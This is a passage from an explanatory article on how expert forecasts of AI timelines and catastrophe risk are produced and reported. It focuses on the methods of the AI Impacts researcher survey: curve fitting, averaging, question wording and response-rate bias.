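# How expert forecasts about AI timelines and risk are made and reported

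## What an AI forecast contains and where forecasts come from

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or beats people at most mental work. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company heads and campaigners publish such forecasts, often alongside estimates of how dangerous the technology will be. Governments and investors use these forecasts when they plan.

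The dates differ widely, even among sources that appeared within about a year of each other. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the October 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027", which Lee (2026) discusses at length in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030 in the second half of 2026. The median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) gives 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation, based on researchers' answers from two years earlier.

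In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much of this spread to people using the same word for different events. But some of it is real disagreement. They note that people in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### The parts of a forecast

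A complete forecast includes an event, a definition of that event, a date or period, a probability, any other assumptions, and reasons. Forecasters use the term "resolution criteria" for the written conditions that determine whether the event has happened.

"AGI is five years away" has an event and something like a date. If someone said it in December 2026, a full version could look like this:

| Part | Vague sentence | Rebuilt forecast |
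|---|---|---|
| Event | "AGI" | A company sells an AI system that outperforms professionals at non-physical work |
| Definition | None | In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Most members of a named expert panel agree that it does |
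| Date | "Five years away" | By December 31, 2031 |
| Probability | None | 50% |
| Condition | None | No government halts or sharply slows AI development before then |
| Reasons | None | The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 380 |

The Forecasting Research Institute gave this definition to its panel in spring 2026. The probability and the condition are only examples. The reason is based on work by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sarma and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents complete half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the length would double between eight and nine times in five years.

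A long, detailed forecast is much easier to get wrong. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work out specific hypotheses in detail even when a particular one is unlikely.

Real forecasts often lack one of the parts. Benaich's "AGI 2027" has no definition, and according to Lee it is the only one of the report's nine predictions with that fault. The omission is odd because Benaich grades the predictions every year, and this one has no conditions to check. The report counted two of the previous ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them.

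Readers are less likely to notice when a forecast leaves out its assumptions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI timelines and scenarios, admitted that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of them had assumed that nobody would. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Under the old wording, readers could not have known whether a moratorium on AI development would count against the forecast or mean that it no longer applied.

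The reasons behind a forecast matter because two people can expect the same near-term progress and still give very different dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much progress toward human-level AI they infer from rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. A forecaster who doubts that benchmarks measure this progress can keep the same date even as scores rise.

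### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts that seem to give dates for the same event may refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed once it is part of widely used products and workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics.

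Computer scientists typically forecast when an AI system will exist, while economists typically forecast when it will transform the economy. A computer scientist might predict "AGI by 2030" and an economist "no major labor impact until 2045", and they could both be right. A laboratory might have a system in 2030 that can do most office work, but hold it back for a while for legal or strategic reasons. Customers would then have to test it, reorganize their work around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Employment figures would change only after many firms had done this, which could easily take until 2045.

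Fifteen years would be quick compared with electricity. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. That lag is a weak guide to how long AI's economic effects may trail its abilities, because software can spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch) and very capable AI might also speed up its own deployment. But a gap did exist in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that AI's abilities had exceeded almost everyone's expectations, while GDP and employment showed no large effect.

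The wording of a question determines which event respondents are forecasting. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so both 2047 and 2116 are forecasts of when a capability will exist. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as also requiring economic deployment, but the question did not ask about deployment. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system and capped its cost, so its forecast date is somewhat closer to deployment.

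The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a narrower event, the "Automated Coder", defined as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the median at mid-2028. That date is not directly comparable to the expert panel's 2050, which covers every office occupation in the economy rather than programming at a few companies.

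Metaculus asks about transformation separately, in questions about the world five years after AGI. Based on answers from only 28 people, the median forecast for the share of Americans in work at that point is 39.7%, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%.

### Medians and cumulative distributions

If a forecaster's median year is 2040, the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come by 2040 as to come later or never. "Median" can also mean the middle answer when analysts put a group's answers in order. A phrase such as "the median expert gives a 50% chance by 2030" combines the two meanings.

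A forecast given as a single year shows little about how unsure the forecaster is. A cumulative distribution shows more, because it gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year. The Metaculus curve for the first general AI system passes 25% in March 2028, 50% in November 2030 and 75% in October 2036. Going from 25% to 50% takes a little over two and a half years, and going from 50% to 75% takes almost six, so the curve has a long tail on the late side. In an older snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters placed 1.7% of the probability after 2199.

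Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent to the AI Impacts survey run by Grace and colleagues gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a continuous curve to each person's answers and combined the curves into one. Both steps involve choices that can affect the result.

A long tail also pulls the median away from the most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year for an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, but his median had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had later medians. The 2027 in the title is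 therefore not the year by which the team thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not.

A median forecast can also depend on a condition. The expert panel's median year of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Under the same condition, the panel gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which makes the overall probability by that year 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Without the condition, the median year therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

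A group's median also doesn't show how much its members differ. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the same panel's earlier forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between experts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known results, because any single event given a 70% probability may not happen even if the forecaster is well calibrated.

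A common way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven. Each wet day scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each dry day scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. If the forecaster had said 90% every day, the average would have been 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every day.

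Exaggerating a forecast always worsens the expected score. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Forecasters also score better when they can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Someone who gave 95% on the seven wet days and 5% on the three dry ones would have averaged 0.0025.

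Nobody can yet grade forecasts of AGI's arrival this way. As the years pass, a date forecast can be scored on yes-or-no questions. If March 2028 comes without a general AI system, the 25% forecast on Metaculus will score 0.0625 and a forecast of 5% will score 0.0025, but that will be only one result about one event. Forecasters can build longer records on nearer questions, such as benchmark scores, though Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vaguely defined ones. They also cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 past AI predictions and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

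### Judgment, models and advocacy

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, sorts timelines into judgment-based forecasts and quantitative models. In a judgment-based forecast, a person weighs the evidence and gives a number. In a quantitative model, the author writes down inputs and a rule for combining them, and readers can change the inputs.

The AI Futures Project offers a simple model of this sort for its Automated Coder, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in mid-2026, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. A skeptic who thinks the doubling time is ten months would get about 42 months.

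Forecasters still use judgment to choose a model's inputs and adjust its output. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because he deferred to colleagues who sensed slower progress than company surveys implied. Another author, Brendan Halstead, thought the 70% chance by January 2030 from the group's full model was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%.

Advocacy has a different purpose from forecasting, but the two can appear together. The AI Futures Project calls its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The scenario still contains a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without that intervention. People also mix advocacy and forecasting when they discuss p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction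 or a comparable catastrophe. The number is that person's judgment, even when people quote it to support a cause.

Public forecasts reach readers through a handful of channels. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organization, found none of the groups it compared especially reliable. The main kinds of source are these:

- Mass surveys, such as the AI Impacts survey, put one set of questions to thousands of AI researchers.
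- Forecasting tournaments set experts and superforecasters (people with an accurate record in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitics) to predict the same events and argue over the answers.
- Standing panels, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel behind the 2050 figure, question the same people repeatedly. Murphy and colleagues found that most of its forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings.
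- Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts that users can revise at any time, and prediction markets do something similar with bets.
- Published models and scenarios lay out the assumptions behind a date, or a sequence of events leading to it.
- Podcasts and long interviews give forecasters hours to explain their reasons. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) notes, however, that most of the famous people in AI make no specific predictions.
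- The heads of AI companies, whose estimates 80,000 Hours summarizes as two to five years, see new systems before anyone else and have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.
- Signed statements and consensus reports record what a large group of people will put their names to, which may not include a date or a probability.

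## The AI Impacts survey: how researchers' answers became a date

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the 2023 survey. In October 2023, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those the team wrote to. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Grace and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) in 2025. Respondents were asked for probabilities and numbers of years, not a single date, and the team calculated the dates from their answers.

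### What the respondents had to answer

The team asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task" better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. For both definitions, the team told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

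High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are difficult to tell apart. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of an occupation they could not take over. Grace and colleagues write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, from October 2025, explains that most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which let the team ask about more subjects without making the survey longer. The team randomly chose some respondents to answer the HLMI question and others to answer the FAOL question, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. The published forecasts use 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

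The FAOL group answered additional questions before its main one. Respondents first estimated when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last taken over, and estimated when that would happen. More of them named a job in computing or mathematics than in any other category.

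The team randomly split respondents a second time, between two forms of the timing questions. Half were given probabilities and estimated how many years it would take until the chance of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given periods and estimated the chance that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period was 40 years, because an earlier survey had used 40 by mistake and the team kept it so that results would stay comparable. Each respondent had the same form throughout and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for every event.

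Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the data in 2024, lists the median raw answers:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

### Fitting a curve to three points

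These answers cannot be combined directly into one forecast because half are years and half are probabilities. The team therefore turned each person's three pairs of years and probabilities into a full cumulative probability curve.

The team first dropped incomplete answers and answers that gave lower probabilities for later years, since an event cannot become less likely to have happened by a later date. Some people had written "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. The team replaced these with 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to the results.

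The curve was a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%. Two numbers fix it completely: one sets its shape, and the other stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. For each person, the team chose the two numbers that made the following sum as small as possible:

Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability in the person's answer and p̂ᵢ is the height of the curve at the same year.

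A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can generally pass through only two chosen points. Suppose someone expects a 10% chance after 10 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 100. Only one gamma curve passes through the first two points, and it reaches 90% after about 35 years, so the fit has to miss at least one of the three answers. The miss would be very small for someone who gave the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, because the gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after about 53 years.

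Adamczewski found that the formula for choosing the curve made the worst fits worse. It treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although near certainty a few points can be a huge change in the odds. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. That turned odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, and recommended a different formula, the log loss:

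−Σ[pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

This rises steeply when a curve gives a probability near 100% to something the respondent doubted. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Neither change affected the combined forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The gamma curve misrepresents some individuals' answers, but it doesn't explain the headline date of 2047.

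### Averaging the curves

The team combined the curves by taking the arithmetic mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The resulting HLMI curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

An average of this kind can be a probability that hardly any respondent would give. If one person's curve is at 90% in 2047 and another's is at 10%, the mean is 50%, which neither of them believes. Adamczewski found a similar split in the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, where respondents fell into two large clusters, one with probabilities near zero and the other near 100%.

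The arithmetic mean also barely changes when a low probability becomes more extreme. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of forecasts is 1% and 10%, and another is 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic means are close, at 5.5% and 5.05%, even though 0.1% is a tenth of 1%.

Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% becomes 1/99 and 10% becomes 1/9. To combine two forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability:

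- For 1% and 10%, √(1/99 × 1/9) is about 0.0335, which is a probability of 3.2%.
- For 0.1% and 10%, √(1/999 × 1/9) is about 0.0105, which is a probability of 1.0%.

With this method, the more extreme forecast lowers the result by more than two thirds. That is an improvement only if the person who said 0.1% had good reason to and wasn't just overconfident.

In practice, the method does not work on the survey data. Many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and many of the fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer cannot tell the difference. A single zero among the odds makes the whole product zero. Adamczewski could get around this only by trimming extreme answers. When he raised everything below about 10% to that level and lowered everything above about 90% to that level, the geometric mean came out close to the team's arithmetic mean. He thought this was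 an extreme amount of trimming, because half the respondents had been asked specifically about the 10% and 90% points.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities also fails, because the people who wrote "never" dominate the result. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000.

The median avoids these problems. Adamczewski used the middle probability at each year instead of the mean, and noted that taking the middle year at each probability gives the same curve. The median curve rises later than the mean curve and then overtakes it, so it shows less uncertainty about the date. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, and said he chose it for convenience.

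### One date from two questions

Adamczewski's larger change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He put both sets of answers into a single pool, giving them equal weight, and calculated one forecast for when machines could do all tasks or occupations. The table compares it with the results he got from the team's own method:

| Answers and method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
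|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 in the JAIR paper.)

Almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers. When Adamczewski applied his other changes to each set separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the originals. Using the median has more effect on the 80% date, which it moves to 2103, earlier than on either of the other two curves.

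Whether 2073 is a better headline depends on why answers to the two questions differ. A date in between is a sensible compromise if respondents had one event in mind and the wording pushed their answers in opposite directions, but if they were thinking of two different events, 2073 isn't a forecast of either one. Adamczewski has moderate confidence in pooling. He points out that the team already pools fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ widely, so anyone who objects to combining different wordings should also object to 2047.

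He also advises against quoting any single year, and suggests saying instead that the surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Even that summary hides most of the disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities for 2048 from 1% to 60%. The charts in the JAIR paper show a much narrower band around the average curve. This band is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it is narrow because the sample was large, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the range of opinion. A band holding 95% of the individual curves would fill nearly the whole chart.

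### How much the wording mattered

The gap between HLMI and FAOL was 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why. It may be a pure framing effect, with people picturing "every task" and "all occupations" differently although the two amount to the same thing. Respondents may also see less of a connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions suggest. The wording and order of the questions differed too. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and only the FAOL group had to think about surgeons and truck drivers first. People who have just chosen the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs, though the survey did not test this.

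Some of the other forecasts are inconsistent in the same way. In the paper's chart, the combined answers put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, and do the same for one of the 39 single tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. That order is impossible if HLMI covers every task. Different people answered different questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves, but the order suggests that respondents did not take "every task" literally.

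For a third, rougher estimate of the date, the team asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need 20 years in total at that rate. The median projection by this method was 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before AI can do everything.

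The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also had a large effect. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away, in 2057. Consistent answers would not depend on the form, because someone who thinks the chance reaches 50% after 20 years should also give a 50% chance within 20 years. But the median respondent with fixed probabilities said 50% would take 20 years, and the median respondent with fixed years gave only a 30% chance within 20 years. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2047 headline date combines the two forms in nearly equal numbers, so a survey that used only one would have produced a noticeably different date.

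Grace and colleagues concede that if small changes in wording matter so much, "even aggregate answers to any particular question are not an accurate guide". They add that the average of many noisy guesses has proved fairly accurate in other settings. But averaging cancels out only errors that differ from person to person. If the wording of a question pushes most people's answers in the same direction, surveying more people won't remove the error.

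### Changes since 2016

Comparisons between years are on firmer ground, because the team kept the questions almost identical, and a bias that affects every survey equally drops out of the difference. Grace and colleagues report these dates:

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
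| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The team tested the shift for statistical significance only among respondents given fixed probabilities, and found it significant. The shift also appears among respondents given fixed years, whose answers imply later dates. Their 2023 answers put the 50% date 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

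The change in who was invited does not seem to explain the shift. In 2022 the team invited only people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The HLMI dates given by 2023 respondents from the original two conferences and by those from the new venues differed by only about three months. Where respondents had studied made more difference, with those who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

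Over the longer period from 2016 to 2023, forecasts moved in both directions. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 14 years earlier, but the date for a 10% chance moved two years later. The team had also asked about 18 narrower tasks in 2016, and respondents in 2023 expected AI to manage 15 of them at a later date than the 2016 respondents had.

Opinions about what would follow HLMI hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within 30 years of HLMI was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also reports divided opinion on whether AI that does most research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years.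 Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument for this likely to be broadly right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely.

### Why 2047 became the headline

The abstract of the JAIR paper reports both dates, one after the other. Most people who cite the survey repeat only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 academic works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

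Seven articles are a small sample, and none of them is press coverage, but some news reports and reviews do the same. VentureBeat ran a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. Sarma and colleagues introduce the survey with the 2047 date and the 13-year shift, and discuss the framing effects later, among the limitations of surveys.

AI Impacts also contributed to this. Its post announcing the previous survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, led with 37 years until an even chance of HLMI. In parentheses, it described the figure as "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers, which had been much later in 2016. The warning was candid, but people repeat a number more readily than its caveat. There is some reason to lead with HLMI, since more than twice as many people answered that question and its date is closer to other forecasts from the time.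 But a reader given only the HLMI date would not know that a slightly different question in the same survey produced a date 69 years later.

### The milestones up to December 2026

The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL may remain untestable for decades, but the survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts could be checked by December 2026. Each respondent estimated dates for four tasks, so each task has around 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory with ample resources could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

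Under this definition, forecasts that were too late are much easier to identify than forecasts that were too early. A successful demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one proves little, because a laboratory may be able to do the task but not have tried.

Some of the forecast dates were too late when the team collected them, because the list included every task from the 2016 survey, whether or not AI could already do it. One task was writing readable code for a simple sorting algorithm, which chatbots could do by October 2023. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so even a finished task gets a date in the future.

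For all but six of the tasks, the combined forecast gave at least an even chance of feasibility within ten years, which means by 2033. At least two of these arrived early:

- **The Putnam competition.** The task was to match the best human entrants in this mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The top human score that year was 90.
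- **Security flaws.** The task was to find and patch a flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users, given one sentence of instruction. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA, automated systems found and patched flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organizers had planted most of the flaws, but the systems also found some real ones.

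The forecasts for mathematics research were the furthest out. Respondents expected AI to write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. The survey's example of such problems was the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the paper's chart, the even-chance date for solving one is later than the date for HLMI, which is 2047. AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

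The proof may not meet the survey's exact wording. The open-problem milestone requires a solution "without more input from humans", and the theorem milestone requires AI to routinely come up with both the statements and the proofs. If the proof counts, it came more than 20 years before the even-chance date.

The novel is harder to judge because a place on a bestseller list depends on the author's name and the publisher's marketing as well as the text. Even so, a 20-year gap is hard to defend when the proof came only about three years after the survey.

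Grace and colleagues noticed that this forecast in effect extended the pattern of early 2024, when AI did well on tests of English and image recognition but trailed people in competition mathematics. The paper also notes that this pattern began to change in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

These results suggest that researchers in 2023 underestimated AI's progress on tasks done entirely on a computer. They are a weaker reason to move the HLMI date, because HLMI also requires machines to do physical work such as wiring a house, another of the 39 tasks. A proof in number theory is little evidence of when a robot will be able to do that.

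### The 2024 survey

All the dates above come from answers given in October 2023, before most of the progress that has since made them outdated. According to the October 2025 FAQ, the results of the next survey were due soon, and they have now appeared. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has the subtitle "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates have moved earlier again, although the announcement does not give any. The announcement also describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, because the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

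## The AI Impacts survey: extinction risk and who answered

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the AI Impacts survey in early January 2024 all made roughly the same claim, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% is a median answer to questions that covered more than extinction, and 85% of the researchers the team contacted did not take part.

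### Four questions about catastrophe

Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in four ways. Every respondent got the first question in the table and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming HLMI exists, how likely is its long-run impact on humanity to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
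| How likely are future AI advances to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| How likely is human inability to control future advanced AI to cause that outcome? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |

For the first question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". For each of the other three, they gave a single probability.

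The median answer to the question about control was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI in general. It should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. But different people answered the two questions, and their answers differed less than the medians suggest. People favor round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the respondents give at least 10%. The share who did was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about control. With groups of this size, a gap of four percentage points could be due to chance.

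### What the 5% means

Stated accurately, the headline is that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. On the first question, 58% did, but 42% gave less than 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so respondents did not agree on 5%. A minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 9%.

The word "extinction" is also too narrow. Three of the questions include "severe disempowerment", which could describe a world where people survive but have permanently lost any say in what happens. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace concedes that the survey cannot separate this outcome from extinction. She sees some evidence that extinction is a small part of the total, because some respondents' comments described other disasters.

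Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The median answer to the first question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI sooner but were somewhat less likely to expect a catastrophe.

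Some people may write 5% when they mean "a small chance, I don't know". A reader suggested this in the comments on the AI Impacts announcement of the results, and treated the median as an upper bound on what AI researchers believe. Grace's answer in the FAQ is that someone whose real guess was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. She adds that the many answers of 10% and more can hardly be failed attempts at tiny numbers. This is convincing for one in a million and less so for 1% or 2%, which a person could easily round up to 5%. (In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, members of the public gave far lower numbers when the question asked for odds of "1 in X".)

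### Who answered

The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 did not work. The 15% response rate is based on the remaining 18,459.

The team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to a random 5% of the researchers and nothing to another 5%. The group offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. The team also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because the team did not want people's views on risk to affect whether they took part. This precaution was imperfect because the emails named some of the team and linked to the earlier surveys.

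Grace and colleagues defend the response rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A commenter on the same announcement, lilly, was unpersuaded, pointing out that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60% and that few large surveys pay respondents so well. Lilly proposed offering $100 to a smaller random sample. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate.

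A low response rate leaves room for non-response bias, but it does not show how large the bias is. That depends on how much more willing people with one opinion were to answer. Suppose a share s of the respondents hold some view, and that people with this view were k times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share among everyone the team contacted is then:

s / (s + k(1 − s))

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Another commenter calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 18%. The commenter thought a threefold difference implausible given that the invitation did not mention risk, and considered 1.5 times a more realistic limit, which would make the true share about 31%.

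The claim that half of researchers give at least a 5% chance is less certain. On the first question, 58% of respondents did, but if they were just 1.4 times as likely to respond as other researchers, the formula puts the share among all researchers below half. The survey is good evidence that a sizable minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that a majority do.

### The team's checks for bias

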